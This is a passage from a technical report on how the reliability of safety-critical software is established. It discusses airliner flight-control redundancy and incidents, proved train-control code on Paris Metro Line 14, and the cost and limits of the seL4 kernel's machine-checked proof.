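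John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that errors are independent in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average. If their errors had been independent, two or more versions should have failed together on at most about 170 of the million inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places.

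The student programs were far less reliable than flight software, so the experiment does not give a rate of shared errors for airliners. Butler and Finelli point out that no feasible experiment could measure that rate. Suppose two versions of a very reliable program fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume that the versions fail independently and estimate a failure rate for the system that is hundreds of times too low.

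Airbus uses different programs anyway. On the A320, two types of computer control the elevators, ailerons and spoilers. They come from different manufacturers and use different processors. Each computer also has two channels with different software, one to send commands and one to check them, so there are four programs in all. If the channels of one computer disagree, it stops controlling the surfaces and another takes over.

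This gives good protection against a coding error, a compiler defect or a flaw in one type of chip, since none of these is likely to affect every computer at once. But Airbus cannot multiply the programs' failure rates together to reach 10⁻⁹, and none of the programs will catch a mistake in a requirement they all share.

Rushby describes one case in which multiplying is legitimate. If a second channel is so simple that it may plausibly be perfect, then

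P(both fail) ≤ P(first fails) × P(second is imperfect).

If the first channel fails on one demand in 10,000 and the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 10 million. The two probabilities can be multiplied because a perfect backup does not fail even on the inputs that programmers find hard. This is a reason to make the backup simpler than the main program, whereas voting schemes usually use several programs of equal complexity.

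### What has gone wrong in service

Investigators have not attributed any fatal airliner crash to certified software that failed to meet its requirements. Rushby knew of none in 2013, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports no commercial crash from a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. But at least two fatal crashes involved software that met its requirements.

Software also caused incidents without deaths, and Rushby traced all of them to flawed requirements. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London. Each of the aircraft's two fuel computers had a backup and a pair of channels that checked each other. Both computers had faults, and one could no longer send its output. The selection rule rated that computer the healthier of the two and put it in charge. The backups stayed off because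 the computers had not both reported that they had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising near Western Australia when one of its three air data units began to send bursts of wrong values. Some were for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Airbus had foreseen false spikes in this measurement and designed the flight computers to ignore a spike and use the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Australian investigators found that a second spike could get through if it arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended. This happened twice in three minutes, and each time the computers responded to the false angle by pushing the nose down. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, some of them thrown against the ceiling.

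The A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with this rule, and the investigators knew of no other case. One event in 28 million hours is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This rate is far above the target for a catastrophic failure but within the 10⁻⁷ allowed for a hazardous one. No test programme could have been expected to find a failure this rare.

The two fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, involved Boeing 737 MAX aircraft and killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS to lower the nose automatically when the angle of attack was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) concludes that MCAS performed as designed, and blames the requirements, the lack of independent checks and a breakdown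 in safety culture.

The error began before anyone wrote code. Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds, so the strictest target in the table did not apply. Software that implemented the MCAS design perfectly would still have crashed the same two aircraft. The hazard analysis determines how much checking follows, so an error there can weaken every later stage.

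Less serious defects are common in certified aircraft. In autumn 2026, the American regulator was investigating a defect that could disengage the automated flight guidance during an aborted landing, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*. Ostrower (2026) reports in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* that this was one of many bugs that had led American airlines to avoid updating the aircraft's flight management software.

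### The A320 recall

An update also led to the largest recent recall. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 was cruising in smooth air over the Gulf of Mexico when its nose dropped without a command. The autopilot corrected it after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, according to the investigators' account on NTSB Reports (2025), a search site for accident records, but 22 people had minor injuries. JetBlue traced the fault to one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs).

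Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its alert to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, placed the vulnerability in one type of elevator aileron computer (ELAC) running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, Airbus had introduced L104 to protect against loss of control.

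European and American regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the computers before the next passenger flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, roughly half of all A320-family jets. Industry sources told RNZ (2025) that for about two-thirds of them, the airline only had to reload the previous software version, L103+. By 1 December, Airbus had fewer than 100 aircraft left to fix. Fixing them this quickly depended on having an older version to reload and on the first failure not killing anyone.

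Engineers have known for decades that radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Daniels (2025) describes how the Airbus A380's landing-gear software guarded against this. The software kept three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted. If radiation changed one copy, the software could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the others. Daniels guesses that L104 added a new function without protecting its data this way.

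The cause is not settled. In April 2026, EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) still called the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and did not mention radiation. If Daniels is right, it matters why the protection was missing. If nobody had required it for the new function, the incident fits Rushby's pattern of flawed requirements. If it was required and the programmers failed to implement it, this would be a rare case of certified flight-control code that injured people because it did not meet its specification.

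## Paris Metro Line 14 and proved train-control software

Airliner makers rely mainly on process and testing. RATP, the public company that runs the Paris Metro, also wanted mathematical proof for Line 14, a driverless line that opened in October 1998. The supplier proved that the safety-critical code met its specification, and the people who built and run the system say nobody has found a bug in that code since.

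### SACEM, the system that came first

RATP turned to proof after an unpleasant surprise with an earlier system, SACEM. It had commissioned SACEM so that trains on the RER A, a suburban line through central Paris, could safely run every two minutes instead of every two and a half. The system brakes a train if the driver breaks a speed limit or passes a stopping point. Its software had more than 60,000 lines of Modula-2 code.

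Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 years of formal methods at RATP*, reports that trials on the line revealed unsafe behaviour in SACEM after engineers had finished validating it by testing. *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (Dehbonei and Mejia, 1994) explains that software experts then wrote down what had to be true before and after each part of the program ran, and proved that the code led from one to the other. The certification authorities asked for a check on these statements, so engineers wrote a formal specification of the finished software and derived the statements again from it, which made them more complete.

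This work exposed dangerous situations that the tests had missed, and the team corrected them before SACEM entered service in 1989. Blanc and Ordioni (2019), in *HLL Tutorial by RATP*, put the number at more than 10, while Bonvoisin's slides for the 2016 paper put it at about 20. If each came from a separate error, that is 0.17 to 0.33 errors per KLOC. This density includes only errors that could endanger passengers, in code that had already passed its tests. RATP detected no unsafe behaviour from SACEM in the next 26 years.

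### The Vital Coded Processor

Proving a program correct does not guard against hardware failures. The shuttle had four computers for that purpose, but SACEM relied on a single processor and a method of coding its data known as the Vital Coded Processor, which Line 14 also uses.

In a simple version of the idea, the computer stores every number multiplied by a constant, such as 97. Then 5 becomes 485 and 7 becomes 679. Their sum is 1,164, which is 97 × 12, the coded form of 12. If a fault flips one bit, the stored number changes by a power of two and is no longer divisible by 97. A random wrong number would still be divisible by 97 one time in 97, so real systems use a far larger constant.

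Checking for multiples of 97 would not catch a processor that reads the wrong variable, skips an instruction or reuses an old value, because the result is still a multiple of 97. The full method therefore adds a signature for each variable and a number that changes on every cycle. Before the system enters service, engineers calculate the signature that the correct sequence of operations must produce. A separate circuit compares this signature with the actual result and cuts the outputs if they differ, which makes the train brake.

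Like the shuttle's four identical computers, the coding offers no protection against a mistake in the program itself.

### The B method on a toy railway

Jean-Raymond Abrial, one of the experts on SACEM, went on to invent the B method. With B, engineers prove a program as they write it. RATP helped pay for Atelier B, a software tool that supports the method, and in 1995 required Matra Transport, the supplier for Line 14, to use it.

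Railways divide their track into blocks and try to ensure that two trains are never in the same block. A simplified version of that rule shows how the method works.

Engineers begin with an abstract model, which describes what the system does but not how. Here, pos(*t*) is the block that train *t* occupies. The model has one operation, which moves a train *t* into a block *b* by setting pos(*t*) to *b*. The operation may run only if *b* is empty.

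They then state an invariant, a property that must always hold. For any two different trains *t* and *u*,

pos(*t*) ≠ pos(*u*).

The tool generates two proof obligations from the model and the invariant. The first is that the trains start in different blocks. The second is that if the invariant holds and *b* is empty, the invariant still holds after the move. The proof of the second works for any two trains. If neither of them moved, nothing has changed for them. If one moved, it is now in *b*, and the other cannot be there because *b* was empty. Together the two obligations cover every sequence of moves, however long. If the designer had forgotten to require that *b* be empty, the second statement would be false and nobody could prove it.

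The next step is refinement, which replaces the abstract model with something closer to a program. Suppose the program keeps a table with one true-or-false entry per block. When a train moves from block *a* to block *b*, the program sets entry *b* to true and entry *a* to false. Engineers link the table to the model with a second invariant, under which an entry is true exactly when a train is in that block. They must then prove that a move keeps the table accurate, which would be impossible if the programmer forgot to clear entry *a*. Entry *b* is correct because a train is now in block *b*, and entry *a* is correct because block *a* is now empty. Block *a* is certain to be empty only because the first invariant rules out a second train there.

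A large program goes through several refinements. The last version is so close to ordinary code that a tool can translate it, in this case into the Ada language.

Line 14's real rules are more complicated. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes how trackside computers use track sensors, optical barriers and the positions that trains report to work out which blocks are occupied. The computers then send each automatic train a point it must not pass.

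### What the proof took

Abrial's *Formal Methods* gives figures for Line 14 and for a driverless shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport. The same supplier, by then part of Siemens, built the shuttle nine years after Line 14.

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Start of service | 1998 | 2007 |
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada produced from B | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
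| Share needing interactive proof | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Person-months of interactive proof | 7.1 | 4.6 |

(Other accounts of Line 14 give about 110,000 lines of B.) The tool proved most of the obligations automatically. For the rest, a person had to guide it. The person-months are a calculation, not a record of time worked: Abrial assumed 15 interactive proofs a day and 21 working days a month. For Line 14,

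27,800 × 0.081 / (15 × 21) ≈ 7.1.

The share of interactive proofs is also uncertain. In *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry*, Leuschel (2021) says the tool proved 83 per cent of Line 14's obligations automatically, which would leave 17 per cent to prove interactively and raise the estimate to 15 person-months. The 83 per cent may come from a different project, because CLEARSY, the company that now develops Atelier B, gives the same percentage for another train-control program.

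By Abrial's figures, proving time per line fell by almost two-thirds from the first project to the second. He credits a tool that automated part of the refinement.

Interactive proof was about a sixth of the work on New York's Canarsie line, where the software on board the trains alone was bigger than all of Line 14's safety-critical code. According to Mentré (2014), in *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, writing the requirements in formal language took 28 of the 55 person-months, or about half. Refinement, interactive proof and functional testing took 9 each.

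The code was also unusually easy to reason about. Dehbonei and Mejia worked on earlier train systems whose programs repeated a fixed sequence of steps and avoided pointers, floating-point numbers and memory allocated at run time. Line 14's proved code likewise runs as a single uninterrupted task every 350 milliseconds. An operating system cannot be so simple, which helps explain why seL4, an operating-system kernel about a tenth as long, took many person-years to prove.

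### Has anyone found a bug?

The strongest claim comes from CLEARSY's *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020), which reports that nobody detected a bug after the proof was complete, whether in validation, in on-site testing or in service. Bonvoisin, of RATP, says the software has not needed modification since 1998. Siemens has also reported no malfunctions.

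All three have a stake in B's reputation. CLEARSY develops the tool, RATP helped fund it and Siemens sells trains controlled by software built with it. None of them has published a log of failures. RATP's statement is still good evidence, because an operator knows whether it has had to install a new version of its safety software.

Boulanger and Gallardo's account of RATP's own checks is harder to reconcile with the claim. A team at RATP, separate from the supplier, built its own models of the safety functions and ran more than 5,000 tests in a simulated environment. During development it made 400 criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies across three versions of the safety-critical software. Before releasing the final version, the supplier corrected all the anomalies that affected safety.

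Boulanger and Gallardo do not say how many of the 110 were in code that the supplier had already proved. The supplier may not have finished the proofs for the early versions. The code may also have matched a B specification that was itself wrong, which RATP's testers would call an anomaly but a B engineer might not call a bug. Either way, the record after 1998 resulted from both proof and a large independent testing effort, so we cannot tell from it what proof alone would have achieved.

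The claim also covers only part of the system. According to Abrial, one-third of the software was developed in B, namely the functions that keep trains apart, stop them and control the doors. A fault in the other two-thirds might delay passengers without contradicting the proof.

Finally, the service record is too short to establish a very low failure rate. If all 17 trains in Abrial's description had run 20 hours a day from 1998 to 2016, they would have accumulated about 2.2 million hours. By the rule used earlier for airliners, that many hours without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 3 / 2,200,000, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This limit is over a thousand times higher than the airliner target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

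### Data about the track

The toy proof works for any number of blocks in any arrangement. Real train-control software is similarly general, and engineers supply separate data for each line describing where the blocks, switches and signals are, how the track slopes, and how well the trains brake. On Line 14, code and data together came to 150,000 lines of Ada, which suggests that over 40 per cent was data.

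The proofs assume that these data have certain properties, for example that every switch has a default position. If a line's data lack one of these properties, the proofs do not apply to its trains, so someone must check the data whenever a line opens or its track changes. RATP's team did this for Line 14 by reconstructing the original data from the generated files and comparing the two, which exposed a great many errors.

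Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues describe the same problem on the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*. The proofs depended on about 300 assumptions. Atelier B could not check 80 of them, often because it ran out of memory, so engineers spent about a month checking those by hand. ProB later checked all 300 in a few minutes and found the same faults the engineers had found.

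Such tools can confirm that the data are consistent and obey the rules. They cannot discover that a surveyor measured a slope wrongly.

### Requirements, and the Cambrian line

The toy railway model also assumes that a train moves from one block to the next instantly. A real train occupies both blocks while it crosses the boundary, so a program that marked the first block clear too early could let another train run into its rear carriages, even though every step of the proof was correct.

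*The Big Picture* (Lecomte, 2021) describes a real project whose developers proved that all of their train-protection software met its specification. The software still could not stop a train precisely at a station, because meeting that specification was not enough to make the train stop there. Lecomte attributes Line 14's success to the effort its engineers spent on the system as a whole.

An incident in Wales showed that a missing requirement can be harder to spot than a wrong one. On the Cambrian lines, a computer in the control centre sends speed limits to a display in each cab and supervises the train's speed. There are no lineside signals. Signallers enter temporary limits through a second system, called GEST.

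Late on 19 October 2017, the main computer detected a conflict between two trains' permissions to move and restarted itself, as its programmers had intended. The restart erased the temporary speed limits from its memory. GEST should have sent them again, and the signallers had to check the limits on GEST's screen against a printed list before letting trains run. The screen showed every limit in place even though the main computer had none of them.

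Four trains ran without the limits the next morning. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h. The railway had set a limit of 30 km/h there so that people crossing would have time to see a train coming. Nobody was hurt, and the train's driver reported the fault, which the three earlier drivers had not done.

Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) traced the incident to a single part of GEST's software, which both sent the limits to the main computer and updated the signallers' screen (*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, 2019). When this part failed, it stopped sending the limits, and the screen kept showing the old information. A corrupted database probably caused the failure, but staff had deleted the evidence while getting the trains running again.

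GEST's designers built it to a lower safety level than was required for controlling train speeds and relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. The check was useful only if the screen got its information by a separate route. Nobody had written this down as a requirement, and RAIB thinks the programmers in Spain, working from specifications prepared in France, probably did not know about it.

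The flaw also went undetected through several reviews. The Cambrian safety case drew on documents from a French high-speed line that was still under development. Engineers on that line later moved the temporary limits into permanent memory so that track staff would not have to check them after each restart. This happened to remove the danger there, but the Cambrian line kept the older design.

GEST's makers do not appear to have proved its software mathematically, so the incident is not a failure of proof. It is also unclear whether a proof would have prevented it. One written requirement said that the screen must always agree with the main computer. If verifiers had assumed that GEST could always read its database, they might have proved that the software met this requirement and left the flaw in place. Without that assumption, the proof would have failed and exposed the problem. The result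 would have depended on whether someone considered what would happen if the database were corrupted.

### Why few suppliers adopted B, and what RATP does instead

In the early 2000s, when RATP began renewing its older lines, only two signalling suppliers, Siemens and Alstom, used B. European procurement rules require fair competition, so RATP could not insist on B. It asked instead for B or another method equally able to prove safety. According to Blanc and Ordioni, it later had to remove even that clause.

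The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, highly recommends formal methods for the most critical software but also accepts processes based entirely on testing. In CLEARSY's experience, companies take up formal methods only when a standard or a customer requires them, or when the methods make some task about ten times faster. B also changes how a company develops software from the first day, and engineers with the right skills were hard to find until the mid-2000s. When RATP tried B for interlockings, the systems that stop signallers from setting conflicting routes, it found the notation too different from what signalling engineers knew.

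Cost may not have been the main obstacle. Leuschel quotes Didier Essamé and Daniel Dollé, who worked on the Canarsie line for Siemens, as saying that B was cheaper than conventional methods over the whole of development. This is a supplier's judgement, and there was no matched project to compare against. Few suppliers use B, but Leuschel estimates that about 30 per cent of the world's radio-based train-control systems use it.

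RATP responded by proving the software itself after the supplier had written it, much as the experts had done with SACEM. Since 2010 it has used a method called PERF. A tool translates the supplier's code into a mathematical model, and RATP's engineers state the safety properties the code must have. A proof program then tries to show that each property holds at the start and that every cycle preserves it. If a property is false, the program produces an example of how it could fail. Sometimes the program can't settle whether a property holds, and the engineers have to supply intermediate steps.

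Bonvoisin reports that every use of PERF up to 2016 revealed unsafe bugs that the supplier's validation had missed, early enough to fix them before the system entered service. He gives no counts. Replacing validation tests with PERF proofs also cut the total validation work by about a quarter. Most of the saving came when software changed and RATP had to check it again.

RATP checks track data with a separate tool, OVADO. That leaves the requirements for the whole railway, a problem Bonvoisin thought was far from solved. In 2016 RATP began using Event-B, a version of the B method for whole systems, to work out what each piece of equipment must do for the trains to be safe. Its engineers want a single proof that runs from the hazards down to the code, which they call their Grail, and they were still working on it in 2019.

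## The seL4 kernel and the cost of a machine-checked proof

Unlike Line 14's safety program, which repeats one fixed sequence of steps, an operating system has to respond to whatever other programs ask, in any order, and some of those programs may be malicious. In July 2009, a Sydney team from the research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales finished a computer-checked proof of seL4, the central part of an operating system. The team published detailed records of the effort, making seL4 one of the best sources on what it costs to prove a general-purpose program correct.

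### A kernel small enough to prove

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with full control of the hardware. Nothing protects the rest of the computer from a bug there. In many operating systems the kernel includes device drivers, file systems and network code, and is millions of lines long.

Designers of a microkernel move as much of this as they can into ordinary programs. The code left in seL4 switches the processor between threads (programs, or parts of programs, that run separately), passes messages between them, divides up memory and delivers signals from the hardware. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives its size in 2009 as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which specifies individual machine instructions.

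seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object, such as a block of memory, and specifies what its holder may do with it. A program without the right capability cannot use the object.

The kernel is small but complex, because cutting a kernel down this far leaves its parts highly dependent on one another (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*). The seL4 team also wanted it to be fast. A project at UCLA in the 1970s had simplified its kernel to make proof feasible, and the result was about ten times slower. The verified seL4 passes a message in 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar unverified kernel.

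### The chain of proofs

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail:

1. The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, including what happens when it fails, but not how.
2. The executable model adds the algorithms and data structures. Developers wrote it as a prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it into logic. They could run real programs on the prototype in a simulator before the kernel existed.
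3. The C code is the kernel itself, which programmers wrote by hand from the prototype.

The team then proved that each level refines the one above, meaning it does only what the higher level allows. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program in which people write the proof and the computer checks every step.

Proving invariants took 80 per cent of the effort in the first refinement, from specification to executable model. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the specification requires the kernel to run some ready thread. The model takes the first thread from a queue, which the C code stores as a chain of memory addresses. As in the railway example, the proof depends on an invariant, here that every thread in the queue is ready. Every kernel operation must preserve this invariant, including operations written for other purposes, such as deleting a thread.

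The chain of proofs originally ended at the C code, so users had to trust the compiler. By 2013 the team had added an automatic proof that the machine code correctly implements the C code.

They also proved security properties of the abstract specification, including integrity, which means that a program cannot change data without the authority to write to it. Integrity also holds for the code, because the refinement proof shows that the code does only what the specification allows. Proving integrity took 7.4 person-months, and the team thinks a proof directly on the C code would have taken about ten times the effort.

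Confidentiality, which means that a program cannot read or infer another program's data without permission, was harder to prove because refinement does not automatically preserve it. In the simplified example, the specification allows the kernel to run any thread that is ready. Code that chose the thread according to a secret value would satisfy that specification, but anyone who watched the order of the threads could learn the secret. The team had to rewrite the specification to remove such choices and then update the existing proofs. This took 18.5 person-months, and the confidentiality proof took another 20.4.

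### What functional correctness rules out

Functional correctness means that the kernel always behaves as its abstract specification describes. The specification never allows the kernel to write past the end of a block of memory, follow a null pointer, lose track of memory or run code that an attacker has injected, so the proof rules out all of these, provided its assumptions hold. Many attacks on ordinary operating systems depend on such errors.

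Gerwin Klein, a member of the team, points out in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that the proof does not establish "security" in general, because someone must first define what security means.

Testing and student projects found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The proof revealed another 144, or about 19 per KLOC of verified code. Few people had used this new code, so the rate is not comparable with those for released software. None of the 144 was a flaw in an algorithm, because the first refinement had already exposed those. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that a programmer had forgotten to update. In one case, the interrupt controller used the value 255 to signal that no interrupt was active, but the code checked for zero. Many of these errors could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

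### Eleven, 20 or 25 person-years

Klein and colleagues break down the effort up to the first complete proof:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design and Haskell prototype | 2.0 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9.0 |
| Abstract specification and executable model in logic | 0.5 |
| First refinement, from specification to model | 8.0 |
| Second refinement, from model to C code | 3.0 |
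| Total | 22.7 |

The two refinements took 11 person-years, which is the figure Daum, Billing and Klein quote for the kernel's proof. Klein's earlier paper gave an estimate of about 12. Adding the specifications and tools brings the total to 20.5, the source of the commonly quoted 20. Klein's figure of 25 person-years covers the whole project, including exploratory work and models that the team later abandoned.

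A team attempting a new kind of proof should expect to build tools and make false starts, so 20 to 25 person-years is the better guide. The seL4 team estimated that it could verify another kernel of the same kind in 6 person-years, or 8 including building the kernel itself.

The proof used about 200,000 lines of Isabelle to cover 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. It did not cover the other 1,200 lines of C, which start the kernel when the computer boots. Later work on speed, security, the machine code and system start-up added about 8.5 person-years, and by 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

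### The cost per line

Klein and colleagues give a cost of $362 per line of code for the 22.7 person-years. That implies

$362 × 8,700 lines / 22.7 ≈ $139,000 per person-year.

Klein's earlier paper gives about $700 per line for 25 person-years, which implies $244,000 per person-year. Its cost per line is nearly double the later figure mainly because it uses a higher labor rate, since the amount of work differs by only a tenth.

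*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) puts the cost at $200 to $400 per line. The white paper came from NICTA and General Dynamics, which sold a related kernel. The lower figure is a guess at the cost of doing similar work again, and the range leaves out most of the later proofs. Including all of them at $139,000 per person-year would bring the total to about $500 per line.

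This is still less than the usual figure for a kernel certified by traditional methods. Gernot Heiser, another member of the seL4 team, discusses the comparison in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), on his blog microkerneldude. The company Green Hills had estimated about $1,000 per line for its high-assurance microkernel, from design to certification. (The seL4 team's 2009 paper gave $10,000 for such work, which the team later corrected as a typing error.) Klein admits that the comparison is not entirely fair. The $1,000 includes certification, which seL4's figure does not. On the other hand, certifiers at that level do not require a proof that extends to the code.

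Heiser estimates that seL4 cost two to three times as much as Pistachio, an unverified microkernel that a similarly skilled university team built in about 6 person-years. This suggests that a well-made kernel with no proof costs roughly $130 to $200 per line. The comparison leaves out the one-off cost of seL4's tools, which would widen the gap, and the cost of finding Pistachio's bugs after release, which would narrow it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues say in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that proof cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering. Their figure probably includes the tools, since a standard cost model predicts 4 person-years for an unverified program of seL4's size.

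### How proofs grow with what they prove

If the cost grew faster than the code, the cost per line would underestimate the cost of larger programs. Daniel Matichuk and colleagues studied this in 2015, using four parts of the seL4 proof and two unrelated projects from a public archive. A large proof is made up of many smaller statements, called lemmas. For each lemma, they counted the distinct definitions in its statement and the lines needed to prove it.

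Within each of the six projects, proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size, so a lemma with twice as many definitions needed about four times as much proof. In the part of the seL4 proof covering the abstract specification's invariants, a quadratic curve accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in proof length. One reason may be that each operation must preserve every invariant, so a kernel with twice as many of both has four times as many combinations to check.

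*Provably Trustworthy Systems* combines this with two other findings about seL4. Longer specifications went with proportionally more code, and longer proofs with proportionally more work. Together, these suggest that effort grows with the square of a program's size. Starting from 11 person-years for 7,500 lines, a program of a million lines would then need

11 × (1,000,000 / 7,500)² ≈ 196,000 person-years,

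compared with about 1,500 if effort grew in proportion to size.

Several problems make such a calculation hard to trust. The three findings are about different quantities, and nobody has shown that the size of a lemma's statement tracks the size of a whole specification. The curves for the six projects also varied widely in steepness. In most of the projects, the pattern was much weaker unless the researchers excluded definitions that a lemma mentioned but its proof never used, and nobody can be certain which definitions those are until the proof is finished. A later study of about 200 projects in the archive found a good quadratic fit in only about 50, though software proofs were prominent among those 50.

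Proof effort also depends on program structure. If engineers can divide a million lines into parts that depend little on one another, they can prove each part separately, and the effort grows with the square of each part's size rather than the whole program's. Klein expects many application programs to be easier to prove than a microkernel for this reason. The formula greatly overestimates the effort for Line 14. It predicts about 1,400 person-years for the 86,000 lines, whereas Abrial estimated seven person-months of interactive proof. Specification and refinement would add to that, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

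Heiser reports another encouraging case, a file system written in a language designed for proof. Verifying two of its functions took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, against 1.4 for seL4. But the two functions had only 500 lines between them, and if effort does grow with the square of size, small programs will always take less effort per line than large ones.

### What it costs to change the kernel

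Every change to the verified kernel obliges the team to repair the proof. A computer rechecks the proofs after each change and identifies the parts that no longer work. Klein and colleagues describe four changes:

| Change | Time to design and write | Time to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimisation | 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
| A new request that combines several existing ones | 1 day | about a week |
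| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use reply capabilities | not recorded | about 1 person-year |

The third change was large, adding 37 per cent to the prototype and altering another 12 per cent. The fourth affected less than 5 per cent of the code. It gave a program that received a message a temporary capability to reply, which the kernel deleted after one use. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions. The new feature did so while sending a message, so the team had to prove that those conditions held in many new places. In some places they did not, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

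The effort a change takes therefore depends more on how many invariants it disturbs than on how many lines it contains. However, the team no longer had to spend time fixing implementation bugs, which is a common kind of change.

### What the proof assumes

The trusted base of the seL4 proof has shrunk since 2009, when it still included the compiler. The proof now assumes that:

- the hardware behaves as the model of it says;
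- the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel are correct;
- the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including the cache of memory address translations;
- the proof tools are sound.

The model also leaves out time, so the proof cannot rule out leaks in which one program learns another's secrets from how long an operation takes. The proof applies only to particular configurations of the kernel. The first verified configuration covered one type of Arm processor with a single core. Every supported Arm platform now has a verified configuration, according to the project's release notes (seL4, 2025), but many options remain unverified.

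*Provably Trustworthy Systems* points out that testing also relies on assumptions. Tests need realistic inputs, and testers often assume that the test equipment behaves like the final product. Even tests that achieve the code coverage aviation regulators require at Level A could miss an error in the cache of address translations. Such an error depends on what data the kernel writes, and tests can exercise every decision in the code without writing the data that triggers it.

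### Pull request 243

In the Hacker News discussion *The SeL4 Microkernel*, one commenter argued that the proof had not prevented a memory corruption flaw, citing a fix to the kernel (pull request 243) and a matching change to the proof (number 453). Others replied that the kernel had only overwritten a register belonging to an ordinary program, or that the code had followed a faulty specification.

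The bug affected requests such as those for the physical address of a page of memory. The kernel put the address into its reply, along with a header describing the message, and then overwrote the header. A program that relied on the header would have misread the reply.

The faulty code was inside the verified part of the kernel, but the proof succeeded because the specification contained the same mistake. In *aspec*, the note attached to the corrected specification, Klein (2021) wrote that the old version "correctly modeled the currently wrong behaviour in C". The correction covered Arm, RISC-V and x86 processors. Nine months later, Barry and Klein (2022) repaired the Arm proofs in *refine+crefine*, adding 234 lines and deleting 131. The July 2024 release notes (seL4, 2024) include a fix matching this description and list several other requests with the same fault.

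The kernel damaged its own reply to the program that had made the request, and the published changes contain no sign that it wrote to any other program's memory, so the defect was less serious than "memory corruption" suggests. But it was still a defect in proved code, and the security proofs could not have caught it, because a garbled reply to the right program violates neither integrity nor confidentiality. seL4's abstract specification is detailed enough to contain ordinary programming mistakes, and this failure is of the same kind as the airliner incidents that Rushby traced to flawed requirements.

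### Crashes outside the proof

Release notes from seL4 (2026) report a more serious defect. In every earlier version, a program with enough authority could crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors, including in verified configurations. The program could keep a capability to a page of memory after removing the table that made the page reachable. If it then requested cache maintenance on that page, the kernel did not check whether the page was still reachable, and the whole system crashed.

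The team had proved that the kernel never crashes, but had assumed that it handles caches correctly, which in this case it did not. The same release fixed a less serious fault in the thread-switching code that could let one thread overwrite another's register value. This fault also affected verified configurations, because the team had assumed that the switching code was correct too.

The worst faults were in unverified configurations. One, on x86 processors, let an attacker run arbitrary code with the kernel's full privileges. Another, fixed in 2025, had let programs crash x86 systems since version 4. These configurations have more features, and the project does not say how many people use each, so comparing the faults cannot measure how much the proof helped. Still, none of the security faults in the release notes for versions 13, 14 and 16 involved verified C code departing from its specification.

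Extending the proofs has also exposed old bugs. Two engineers independently found a fault in the handling of timers for virtual machines, one of them while working on the integrity proofs for 64-bit Arm processors. Work on proofs for a newer scheduling system revealed several of the issues fixed in 2026.

### A helicopter under attack

Few useful systems are as small as seL4, so its designers intend it to keep the dangerous parts of a larger system away from the critical ones. Klein describes a device that connects a terminal to one of two secret networks at a time and must never let information pass between them. The device runs several copies of Linux, each about a million lines long. Engineers don't have to trust any of these copies, because the kernel limits what each can access. While the device is running, the only other software they have to trust is a manager of about 2,000 lines.

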